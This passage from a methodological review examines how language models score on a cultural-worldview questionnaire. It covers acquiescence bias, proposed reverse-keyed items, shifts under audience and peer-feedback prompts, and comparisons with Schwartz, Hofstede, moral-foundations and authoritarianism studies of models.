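We can't tell from the published scores which of these readings is right, because four scores are not enough to determine four traits and a bias. If GPT-4o has no bias, its four scores equal its traits. If it has a bias of 0.5, its traits would be 3.19 on hierarchy, 4.03 on egalitarianism, 3.63 on individualism and 2.44 on fatalism, making it close to neutral on hierarchy and clearly opposed to fatalism.

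If the nine models differed mainly in how readily they agree, all four scores would rise and fall together. However, correlations calculated from the published averages are about −0.5 between fatalism and individualism and −0.1 between fatalism and egalitarianism. Readiness to agree is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences between the models, although nine models are too few to rule much out. A bias toward agreeing that all nine share would raise every score without affecting these correlations.

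Some of the differences may come from how often the models give extreme ratings. InternLM2.5, for example, may simply tend to choose the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the response model has no term for such a tendency.

### Subtracting each model's average

A common correction is to subtract a respondent's overall average from each of their scores. Haslett and colleagues did this in their comparison of Chinese and American models, and Rozen and colleagues did it before ranking values, following the usual practice in research on Schwartz's theory. Applying the correction to the SWQ averages gives these figures.

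| Model | Average of the four scores | Hierarchy | Egalitarianism | Individualism | Fatalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.82 | −0.13 | +0.71 | +0.31 | −0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.82 | −0.18 | +0.69 | +0.39 | −0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.80 | −0.18 | +0.76 | +0.39 | −0.97 |
| Phi-4 | 3.80 | −0.21 | +0.67 | +0.24 | −0.71 |
| GLM-4 9B | 3.71 | −0.05 | +0.64 | +0.21 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.68 | −0.24 | +0.74 | +0.36 | −0.87 |
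| InternLM2.5 20B | 3.68 | −0.15 | +0.54 | +0.22 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.66 | −0.22 | +0.75 | +0.55 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.63 | −0.17 | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.75 |

If a model's bias adds the same amount to every worldview, the subtraction removes it completely. This changes some comparisons between models a good deal. On hierarchy, GPT-4o's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09, and InternLM moves from sixth place to third. The order of the four worldviews within each model can't change, because all four scores move by the same amount.

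However, the new scores are purely relative, so they lose any real tendency to endorse all four outlooks. GPT-4o's −0.13 on hierarchy means that it agreed with those statements a little less than with the average SWQ statement, not that it opposes hierarchy. Treating zero as neutral assumes that the model's true scores on the four worldviews average exactly 3.

The corrected scores must also add up to zero, so a model that scores high on one worldview must score low on another. If the four scores have equal variances, their average correlation is −1/3, even when the original scores were unrelated. Researchers could easily mistake this negative correlation for the opposition between worldviews that Cultural Theory predicts.

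The bias towards agreement is also unlikely to be equal across worldviews. A model that averages 4.53 on egalitarianism is already near the top of the scale, so the bias would raise its fatalism score more. Subtracting the same number from both scores would therefore lower egalitarianism too much and fatalism too little. It also wouldn't remove differences in boldness or any tendency to give the socially approved answer.

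A researcher couldn't safely reuse a bias estimate from another test either. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire, less stable between questionnaires, and least stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

### A balanced version of the questionnaire

A better solution is to write the missing reverse-keyed items. Each of the 32 themes could keep ten of its forward-keyed statements and gain ten reverse-keyed ones, leaving the total at 640. These pairs are invented.

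| Theme | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on rules (hierarchy) | "A club runs best when written rules settle most questions." | "A club runs best when members settle questions as they come up." |
| Fair distribution (egalitarianism) | "A company should keep the gap between its highest and lowest pay small." | "A company should pay its best people whatever it takes to keep them." |
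| Independent decisions (individualism) | "People should choose a career for themselves, whatever their family thinks." | "People should give their family a real say in their choice of career." |
| Helplessness (fatalism) | "Ordinary people can do little to change how their town is run." | "Ordinary people who organise can change how their town is run." |

The reverse-keyed statements should be positions that a reasonable person might hold. If the reverse of a statement about fairness endorses cruelty, every model will reject it, and the pair will measure whether the model gives socially acceptable answers. Reverse-keyed statements should also avoid simple negation, which language models handle unreliably.

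Reverse-keyed statements are harder to write for Cultural Theory because each worldview has several rivals. A reverse-keyed hierarchy statement that praises competition would also measure individualism, creating a built-in negative correlation between the two scales. The statement about club members settling questions as they come up is safer, since egalitarians and individualists could both accept it.

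Half the difference between the two means would then give a model's score on each worldview, and half their sum would give its bias. If the bias were about the same on all four worldviews, subtracting a single number would be a reasonable correction for that model. If answers varied as much as GPT-4o's on hierarchy, 80 statements of each kind would give fairly precise estimates of both score and bias, each with a margin of error of about 0.18, the same as for GPT-4o's present hierarchy score.

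Testing whether traits or biases drive the differences between models would require more models. With nine, the forward–reverse correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.37 for 28 unrelated models.

Meyer and colleagues also mention an easier option that nobody has tested, which is to keep the existing items and reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree". This would reveal a preference for high numbers but not a preference for agreeing, because agreement would still count toward the worldview on every item.

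## How the answers move when the model is told about an audience or its peers

The published SWQ profiles come from a single basic prompt, so they can't show whether a model's readiness to agree depends on how the researcher asks. In the second half of their study, Li and colleagues gave the nine main models the same statements with four other prompts, all of which mention other people.

### Social referencing and the four extra prompts

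Li and colleagues took the idea from research on social referencing. A baby who sees an unfamiliar toy looks at a parent's face, then reaches for the toy or backs away depending on the parent's expression. Adults also adjust their attitudes to what the people around them seem to think, especially when unsure.

One prompt adds a notice that other people will refer to the model's answer, which may influence their decisions. The other three show the model the previous round, state that none, one or four of five participants agreed with its answer, and ask for an "updated answer". The participants are fictitious.

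Only the last three prompts resemble social referencing. The audience notice reverses the roles, since other people will be looking to the model for guidance. The peer feedback is vaguer than a parent's facial expression because it doesn't include the participants' own ratings. Disagreement with a rating of 5 can only mean that it was too high, but disagreement with a 3 could mean that it was too high or too low.

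### The audience notice

Each of the nine models has four scores, one for each worldview, making 36 in total. The notice changed these scores by an average of 0.05, with 16 going up, 19 going down and one staying the same. Li and colleagues compared each model's two ratings of every statement and found statistically significant changes in 14 of the 36 scores, seven up and seven down, where chance alone would produce about two. The largest change was in Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores fell on all four worldviews, by between 0.08 and 0.18.

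So the notice probably had some effect, but not a consistent one. This may be because it didn't indicate what the audience would like to hear. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), where the models were told their peers' preference, five of six conformed more when they were also told they would be evaluated. Li and colleagues didn't test a neutral sentence of similar length, so the small changes might not be due to the mention of an audience.

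### The peer feedback

Peer feedback had much larger effects on some models. The table shows three very different cases.

| Model and worldview | Audience notice | None of five agree | One agrees | Four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, hierarchy | 3.46 | 2.83 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B, egalitarianism | 4.38 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B, individualism | 4.06 | 2.98 | 3.31 | 4.20 |
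| Gemma 3 27B, fatalism | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, hierarchy | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, egalitarianism | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, individualism | 3.99 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, fatalism | 2.81 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| GLM-4 9B, hierarchy | 3.66 | 3.98 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| GLM-4 9B, egalitarianism | 4.30 | 4.71 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| GLM-4 9B, individualism | 3.88 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.45 |
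| GLM-4 9B, fatalism | 3.00 | 3.71 | 3.77 | 3.84 |

When Gemma is told that nobody agrees, its individualism score falls by more than one point, over three times the 0.31 gap between the highest and lowest of the nine models under the basic prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash's individualism score also falls, by 0.60. Qwen's scores barely change, except for a small rise in fatalism.

GLM's scores rise on all four worldviews whether the participants agree or not. Conformity can't explain this, because a model that yields to disagreement should support equality less when nobody agrees, yet GLM's egalitarianism score rose by 0.41 in that condition. Some of the four worldviews conflict with each other, so the rise looks more like a greater tendency to agree with any statement.

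GPT-4o's scores on hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism did not change between the audience notice and the prompt in which four participants agreed. The confidence intervals around these differences have zero width, which is possible only if GPT-4o repeated all 480 ratings exactly. The audience notice alone had changed some of its ratings on each of these worldviews. Seeing its earlier answer together with approval seems to have kept GPT-4o from changing its ratings.

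### What the effect sizes measure

Li and colleagues analysed the audience condition and the three feedback conditions with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It produces an F value, which compares the variation between conditions with the leftover variation. It also gives partial eta-squared, the share of the two combined that is due to the conditions:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{condition}}}{SS_{\text{condition}} + SS_{\text{error}}} = \frac{df_1 F}{df_1 F + df_2}$$

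$SS$ is a sum of squares, and $df_1$ and $df_2$ are the degrees of freedom. With four conditions, $df_1$ is 3. For Gemma's individualism, F is 688.34 and partial eta-squared is 0.973, which implies that $df_2$ is 57. In this design $df_2$ equals $3(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of units measured in every condition, so $n$ must be 20.

Li and colleagues presumably averaged each worldview's 160 ratings in 20 groups of eight, perhaps taking one statement from each theme for each group, but they don't describe this step. In their written account, they treat each language model as one unit, which would give nine units rather than 20.

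Averaging raises partial eta-squared even when the scores move no further. If the eight statements in a group fluctuate independently, averaging them cuts the error variance to about an eighth. F stays roughly the same, because there are also only an eighth as many units. But $df_2$ drops from 477 to 57, which raises partial eta-squared. The last column of this table estimates partial eta-squared for 160 separate statements, assuming the same F.

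| Model and worldview | Range of the four scores | Reported partial eta-squared | Estimate for 160 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, individualism | 2.98–4.20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GLM-4 9B, fatalism | 3.00–3.84 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, hierarchy | 3.38–3.64 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, individualism | 4.03–4.24 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The change in scale points is a better guide to the size of a shift than partial eta-squared. Gemma's shift is large on both measures. DeepSeek's is a fifth of a point, though its partial eta-squared of 0.54 makes it look much larger.

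Gemma's egalitarianism rises by 0.29 when the number of agreeing participants goes from none to one, and by another 0.60 when it goes from one to four. Li and colleagues also conclude from the larger second rise in scores that the effect of agreement accelerates, but that step adds three participants, so Gemma's rise per participant falls from 0.29 to 0.20.

Li and colleagues' statistical evidence for acceleration depends on how they number the conditions. If they use 0, 1 and 2, the squared term meant to detect a curve is 0, 1 and 4, which has a correlation of 0.96 with the original numbers. The squared term therefore picks up any straight-line trend, and its correlation with Gemma's egalitarianism is 0.94. When they use −1, 0 and 1, which separates the curve from the line, that correlation is 0.19 and not significant.

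### Fatalism in the text and in the tables

Li and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that fatalism generally decreases when most participants agree, which they suggest is because people socially discourage fatalistic beliefs. All nine models score higher on fatalism when four participants agree than with the audience notice alone, and the difference is significant for eight of them. Compared with the prompt in which nobody agrees, six models score higher and three lower.

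The paper names Gemini and GLM as examples of the decrease. Gemini's score falls from 2.86 when no peers agree to 2.66 when four do, but GLM's rises from 3.71 to 3.84. The paper also describes GLM as shifting towards neutrality on fatalism, although its score started at exactly 3.00, the neutral midpoint, and moved well away from it.

The paper also contains smaller errors. Li and colleagues list GPT-4o among the models with significant effects on all four worldviews, then report that its fatalism was unaffected. In one follow-up test, Qwen's fatalism falls after negative feedback, but the averages show a rise. Some of Phi-4's test results under hierarchy are copies of its fatalism results. These errors don't change the average scores, which are the safest part of the study to rely on.

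### The missing control

Unlike the audience notice, the feedback prompts show the model its earlier answer, report what the participants thought and request an update. The study has no condition in which the model answers again without feedback, so any of these differences could explain a change from the audience score.

Repeating a question can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open-weight models each factual and reasoning question twice. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer.

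| What came before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Without the no-speaker condition, the whole effect would have looked like peer pressure, though most of it occurred without any peers. The percentages don't carry over to the SWQ, where the questions have no correct answer and the feedback doesn't propose one, but a test of peer pressure there would also need a no-speaker condition.

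Seeing an earlier answer can instead make a model less likely to change it. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tends to stick with an answer shown as its own, but not with one attributed to another model. This fits GPT-4o's 480 identical ratings. However, asking for an "updated answer" suggests that the model should change something.

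The most useful control would show the earlier answer and ask for an update without mentioning any participants. Another would repeat the question without showing the earlier answer. If GLM's scores rose just as much under the first control, peer opinion could not be the cause.

The three feedback prompts differ only in the reported level of agreement, so comparing scores across them isolates its effect. This table gives each model's score with four participants agreeing minus its score with none agreeing, calculated from the published averages.

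| Model | Hierarchy | Egalitarianism | Individualism | Fatalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.68 | +0.89 | +1.22 | +0.25 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | +0.74 | +0.37 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.55 | +0.47 | +0.62 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.33 | +0.04 |
| GLM-4 9B | +0.21 | +0.05 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.18 | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
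| Phi-4 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

The reported agreement clearly affects Gemma, Gemini and InternLM, but hardly affects Qwen. It explains only a small part of GLM's rise, most of which occurs even when nobody is reported to agree.

Even this comparison doesn't show that a model interpreted the feedback as peer opinion. With the audience notice, InternLM rated nearly all the fatalist statements 3. After feedback that four of five participants agreed with its answers, it changed about nine in ten of them to 4, although agreement with a neutral answer is no reason to change it. InternLM may have interpreted the feedback as agreement with the statements themselves, or it may have copied the 4 from "4 out of 5", which looks like a rating on a five-point scale. Reporting the same share as eight out of ten would test the second possibility.

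### Peer opinion in other studies of values

Other researchers have found that models yield to peers on questions of value, and that some yield much more than others. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, showed models the responses of five other agents to questions about 56 values, having prompted some of those agents to take extreme positions. They then fitted a straight line

$$y = \beta\bar{x} + c$$

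where $\bar{x}$ is the peers' average score on a value and $y$ is the model's own score, both from 0 to 10. A slope $\beta$ of 0.6 means that the model's score rises by 0.6 points for each point its peers rise.

The average slope was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models rank in the same order in the SWQ data, where the reported agreement shifts their scores by an average of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.15. Three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, but the result weakly suggests that susceptibility to peers is partly a feature of the model. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the slopes as fixed properties of the models, because they apply to one procedure.

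Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, used a prompt very close to the SWQ's. They assigned the model an earlier "yes" or "no", told it what share of its ten peers disagreed and asked for a final answer. They varied the share in steps to find the point at which a model switched half the time. On whether it valued green energy, Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from "yes" only when about 85% of peers disagreed, but from "no" at 63%. On whether it had positive feelings about green energy, it switched from "yes" at 63% and from "no" at 93%. GPT-4o mini switched more easily, usually at 40–50% disagreement.

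Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare this asymmetry to human biases, such as giving more weight to negative information. A simpler explanation is that peers can more easily push a model towards the answer it would have given anyway. For example, models often deny having feelings, which would make it hard to move them from "no" on the second question. Recording each model's answer when none is assigned would help decide between these explanations.

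*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reran an experiment in which people rated political statements, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. In the rerun, twelve models played 341 of the participants. The correlation between the change in a rating and the distance from the first rating to the peers' average was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight.

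This measure can exaggerate conformity, because both quantities it correlates are differences from the first rating. If a model happens to give an unusually high first rating and a more typical second one, it appears to move towards its peers. Gemma 3 27B, the most easily moved model in the SWQ study, had a correlation of 0.34, which is not significantly different from the human figure, although a correlation measures how regularly ratings move towards the peers, not how far.

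### An adaptable profile or a response to the prompt

Li and colleagues see the results as a stable profile that adapts to its social setting. The best evidence for this is that 34 of the 36 profiles from the four extra prompts keep the four worldviews in the same order as the basic prompt. The two exceptions are both from InternLM, which scores higher on fatalism than on hierarchy when one participant or none agrees. Gemma keeps the order even though its scores fall sharply. However, all nine models have the same order under the basic prompt, so it doesn't distinguish one model from another.

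The differences between models are much less stable. GLM ranks seventh of the nine models on egalitarianism under the basic prompt, but when told that nobody agrees with it, it scores highest on egalitarianism, hierarchy and fatalism. Which model ranks as most egalitarian therefore depends on the prompt. For comparisons between models, it is more accurate to treat the scores as responses to a particular prompt than as a lasting profile.

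The idea of a profile that is both stable and adaptable is also hard to test, because it fits both Qwen, whose answers hardly move, and Gemma, whose answers move by a point. Researchers could make it testable by predicting which models' answers will move, in which direction, and by how much more than when the question is simply repeated.

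## Other questionnaires that cover authority, equality, autonomy and fate

The nine main models all preferred equality to hierarchy and fatalism. That preference could come from the models themselves or from the statements that GPT-4o wrote for Li and colleagues. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave language models older psychological questionnaires on similar attitudes, developed with human respondents. Their results offer a partial check on the SWQ.

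Many of these instruments belong to three research traditions. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared national cultures using surveys of IBM employees. Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which Rozen and colleagues used for their "Value Anchor" prompts, has ten basic values in its best-known version. Moral Foundations Theory, by Jonathan Haidt and others, traces moral judgement to quick intuitions about separate concerns such as harm, fairness and authority.

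| Attitude | Instrument | What it scores | Sample item or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power distance (Hofstede) | How far less powerful people accept unequal power | Was a junior employee right to challenge a manager in a meeting? |
| Authority | Authority foundation | Moral concern for respect and order | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." |
| Authority | Conformity (Schwartz) | Restraint that keeps social life smooth | "He tries never to disturb or irritate others." |
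| Authority | Power (Schwartz) | A wish for control and status | "He wants people to do what he says." |
| Authority | Right-wing authoritarianism | Submission to authority, aggression on its behalf, attachment to convention | The country needs law and order instead of more civil rights |
| Equality | Social dominance orientation | A preference for some groups to dominate others | "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." |
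| Equality | Universalism (Schwartz) | Concern for everyone's welfare and for nature | Everyone should have equal opportunities in life |
| Equality | Equality foundation | Moral concern for equal treatment and outcomes | The world would be better if everyone earned the same |
| Autonomy | Individualism (Hofstede) | Priority of personal goals and rights over the group | Should an employee finish a personal project or help the team meet a deadline? |
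| Autonomy | Self-direction (Schwartz) | Independence in thought and choice | He likes to plan and choose his own activities |
| Fate | Locus of control | Whether people think they or outside forces control their lives | "Fate often gets in the way of my plans." |

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) wrote the two Hofstede tasks for language models in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*. The Schwartz items come from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me").

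### Authority

Schwartz's conformity and power values both concern authority, but conformity means deferring to others and power means being in charge. In their review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) concluded that models lean towards conformity and against power, based mostly on tests of older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama series. An assistant that follows instructions and doesn't seek control would answer this way. Whether such an assistant appears to favour authority depends on which of the two values a researcher looks at.

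Low power scores can also mean that an item doesn't apply. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the 40-item version of the questionnaire to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. He grouped the ten values into four clusters and used a regression to estimate how each cluster changed the odds of a higher rating. DeepSeek's odds for the power and achievement cluster were about an eighth of what the other results would predict. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 91% of the predicted odds.

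DeepSeek's explanation was that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or desire to impress others. Gemini's explanation was similar but described being useful as a kind of success, and its answer was "a little like me". The difference in their scores may therefore reflect how each model handles questions about a human life rather than its attitude to people who want power.

Authoritarianism scales avoid some of this difficulty because most of their items are about society. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) used 15 of these scales in *AuAu*, a test of 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States. They calculated how often each model gave an authoritarian answer, either by agreeing with an authoritarian statement or by disagreeing with its opposite. The rates ranged from under 20% to over 50%, but dropped sharply when the models wrote political texts for users.

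Einwiller and colleagues regard any rate above zero as a sign of authoritarian leanings. However, on a scale with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, a model that agreed with every statement would score 50% even if it had no such leanings. Rates near 50% are therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for the two kinds of item.

The models' country of origin didn't predict their scores. Grok 4.1 Fast from the United States, EuroLLM from the EU and GigaChat from Russia had the highest rates. Olmo 3 7B's developers released versions from several stages of training, and every later version gave more authoritarian answers on the rating scales than the base model.

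These scales also measure something narrower and harsher than hierarchy in Cultural Theory. Douglas's hierarchists want ranks and rules that serve the whole group, and they can want these without supporting harm to dissenters. People can also be authoritarian and dislike hierarchy. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) notes that psychologists associate left-wing authoritarianism with support for censorship and aggression against hierarchies.

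The evidence on power distance is much weaker. Fenech-Borg and colleagues gave two models 200 prompts, half on power distance and half on individualism, and collected one reply to each. GPT-4 scored −1.05 on power distance and 1.21 on individualism, while Baidu's ERNIE Bot scored 0.76 and −0.89. They attributed the contrast to English and Chinese training text, but two models from different companies differ in many other ways. It is also unclear which Chinese model they tested, because they name both ERNIE Bot and an Alibaba model as examples when describing their method. Haslett and colleagues found no such national split in their larger comparison.

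### Equality

Social dominance orientation is the closest to a direct opposite of egalitarianism, but few scores are available for individual models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including the current version of the social dominance scale. Thirty-nine models gave usable answers to all 16 dominance items. The analysis standardised the answers across models, so the scores show how models differ from one another, but not whether a typical model accepts or rejects group dominance. Einwiller and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Ozegalska-Lukasik and Lukasik that also used the scale, but don't describe its scores.

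There is more evidence on universalism, which Segerer's study groups with benevolence, or care for people close to oneself. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for this cluster as for the one containing self-direction. But the cluster's ratings don't measure support for equality alone, because they also cover benevolence and universalism items on other subjects, such as "He strongly believes that people should care for nature."

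Universalism did less well in *Value Portrait*, a test that Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built from 104 real questions people had put to chatbots, an internet forum or an advice columnist. One question was whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply, and also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. A reply became a universalism item if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters cared about universalism.

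This procedure uses people's own values to determine what an item measures, whereas the experts who checked the SWQ judged only the wording. The difference matters because when Han and colleagues tried the procedure on samples from two existing datasets, only 5% and 10% of the items matched the value labels that annotators or models had given them.

The new labels are quite noisy, though. With 46 raters, a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 arises by chance about 4% of the time. The 520 replies and ten values make 5,200 possible links, so chance alone could produce about 220 of the 549 that the researchers found. The labels still carry information, because when Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, worked out labels from four-fifths of the raters, those labels helped predict the ratings of the rest.

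Forty-four models then rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and Han and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating from its scores. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. Universalism was close to neutral, a much weaker result than egalitarianism's clear first place in the SWQ. This doesn't show that models are indifferent to equality, because noisy labels pull every score towards neutral.

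The third source of evidence is research on moral foundations. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six models 90 short stories about someone breaking a moral norm. The models rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 0 to 4, and went through all the stories five times in different orders. They judged unfairness most harshly (2.86 on average) and disloyalty least harshly (1.50). They rated violations of authority significantly lower than unfairness and, by a narrow margin, than harm.

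The repeated runs also show how consistent the ratings were. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance between stories and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeated ratings of the same story. A value of 1 means that the runs agree perfectly.

| Model | All stories | Fairness | Authority | Liberty |
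|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Every model was less consistent on authority than on fairness, but its attitude to authority may still be stable. If a model rates nearly all the authority stories 2, $\sigma_v^2$ is small, so a few changed ratings can produce a low consistency score while hardly moving the average. The consistency scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the prompt told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning.

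Oliver and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with people's, so the authority stories may simply describe milder offences. The fairness stories are also more about cheating than inequality, so a model could condemn every cheat in them and still defend large differences in pay. Later versions of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward in line with contribution), as Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) explain in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*.

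### Autonomy

Value Portrait most clearly supports the SWQ result that individualism ranks second, since self-direction was among the top values in most of the 44 models.

Segerer's results don't agree. His cluster containing self-direction had almost exactly the same odds of a high rating as the one containing conformity, tradition and security. The clusters may hide a difference, because the one with self-direction also includes items about surprises and having a good time, which a model may reject as irrelevant to itself. The other cluster includes an item about religious duty, which a model may reject for the same reason. Separate scores for self-direction and conformity would show whether these three models rate them differently.

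Some of the moral stories described violations of liberty. Models rated these significantly more severely than disloyalty, which received the lowest ratings. Oliver and colleagues contradict these results in their discussion, where they state that models rated violations of liberty least severely. They infer from this that models are not very sensitive to interference with people's autonomy.

### Fate

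Evidence on fate is lacking because nobody seems to have published locus-of-control scores for individual models. The sample item about fate in the table comes from a four-item scale in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025), a study of how writing with AI help affects people's sense of control.

Plisiecki and colleagues gave models the Spheres of Control Scale, a 30-item locus-of-control questionnaire. Only 17 of the 50 models gave usable answers to every item. As with social dominance, the standardised scores can't show whether models are fatalistic.

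Locus-of-control scales may not suit language models. One item on the four-item scale states that what the respondent does is mainly determined by others. This is literally true of an assistant that responds to users' requests, so agreeing would not be a sign of fatalism. The SWQ avoids this problem if its statements are about people in general. A locus-of-control test for models could do the same by asking, for instance, whether tenants who organise are likely to get their building repaired. Without such a test, there is no independent check on the SWQ's fatalism scores.

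### Why the scores do not convert

Power-distance and conformity scores can't be converted directly into points on the SWQ's hierarchy scale, because the questionnaires score answers differently. A 3 is the midpoint on the SWQ, "a little like me" on the Schwartz questionnaire, and one step below the most severe rating for the moral stories. Value Portrait scores are relative to each model's own average.

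Rescaling can't solve this unless the same models answer both questionnaires. If they did, the best straight-line prediction of a score $y$ on one from a score $x$ on the other would be

$$\hat y = \bar y + r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(x-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The typical error would be $s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Even with a correlation of 0.6, this is 80% of the standard deviation, so the prediction would be only slightly better than giving every model the average score.

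Hofstede's dimensions raise a further difficulty because they describe countries. He calculated them from national averages, and answers that correlate across countries need not correlate across people in the same country, let alone across language models.

The concepts also differ, even when they share a name. For example, a market trader who admires competition and opposes price controls is an individualist in Cultural Theory's market sense. If she also shares her profits with a large extended family and puts its needs before her own, she is a collectivist in Hofstede's sense. If she is in the trade because her parents chose it for her, she is low on self-direction. If she had chosen it herself, against their wishes, her self-direction would be higher and the other two classifications would stay the same.

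Models seem to show a similar pattern. Those in the Value Portrait study scored high on self-direction and low on achievement, which covers ambition and getting ahead. The SWQ's individualism score averages both kinds of theme, so it may combine some on which models score high with others on which they score much lower.

### How far the instruments agree

Conversion isn't necessary for a rougher comparison, which is whether each instrument puts equality and autonomy above authority.

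| Study | Equality | Autonomy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Highest of four | Second | Third, but above the midpoint |
| Segerer | In the highest-rated cluster | Its cluster ties with conformity's | Conformity's cluster ties with autonomy's |
| Ye and colleagues | High | Not among the favoured values | Conformity high, power low |
| Han and colleagues | Near neutral | High | Conformity near neutral, power low |
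| Oliver and colleagues | Fairness highest | Liberty above loyalty | Below fairness and harm |
| Fenech-Borg and colleagues, GPT-4 | Not measured | High | Low |
| Fenech-Borg and colleagues, ERNIE Bot | Not measured | Low | High |

The Schwartz studies agree most about power. Models mostly don't describe themselves as wanting control over others, but this is weak evidence about whether they think other people should respect authority. In most of the studies, models also place equality or fairness above authority, though in Value Portrait universalism and conformity are both near neutral. The evidence that models put autonomy above authority is mixed, because the result depends on whether authority means commanding or conforming.

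### What a shared format could explain

A habit of agreeing is unlikely to explain the preference for fairness over authority. In the moral stories, a model that gave high ratings to everything would condemn disrespect as strongly as cheating. Han and colleagues also averaged the results over prompts that listed the answer options in both orders.

Socially approved answers are a more serious problem because they could produce the same preference in every format. Song and colleagues showed that models can usually tell what a standard questionnaire measures. They gave seven models an item and the definition of a value or personality trait, and asked whether the item measured it. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.69 for the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire but only 0.09 for Value Portrait. A model that recognises that an item is about power could reject it because wanting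 power sounds bad.

They then rewrote the Schwartz items to make the values less obvious. The value an item measured explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings on the original items and 43% on the rewritten ones. The drop could be due to chance, but a comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions also suggests that the wording matters. Tuning raised the figure from 42% to 61% on the original items and left it at 45% on the rewritten ones. So training may teach models to give value-consistent answers mainly when the value at stake is obvious. When Song and colleagues instead estimated values from the probabilities that models assigned to whole replies to users, power ranked higher in all eight models they tested.

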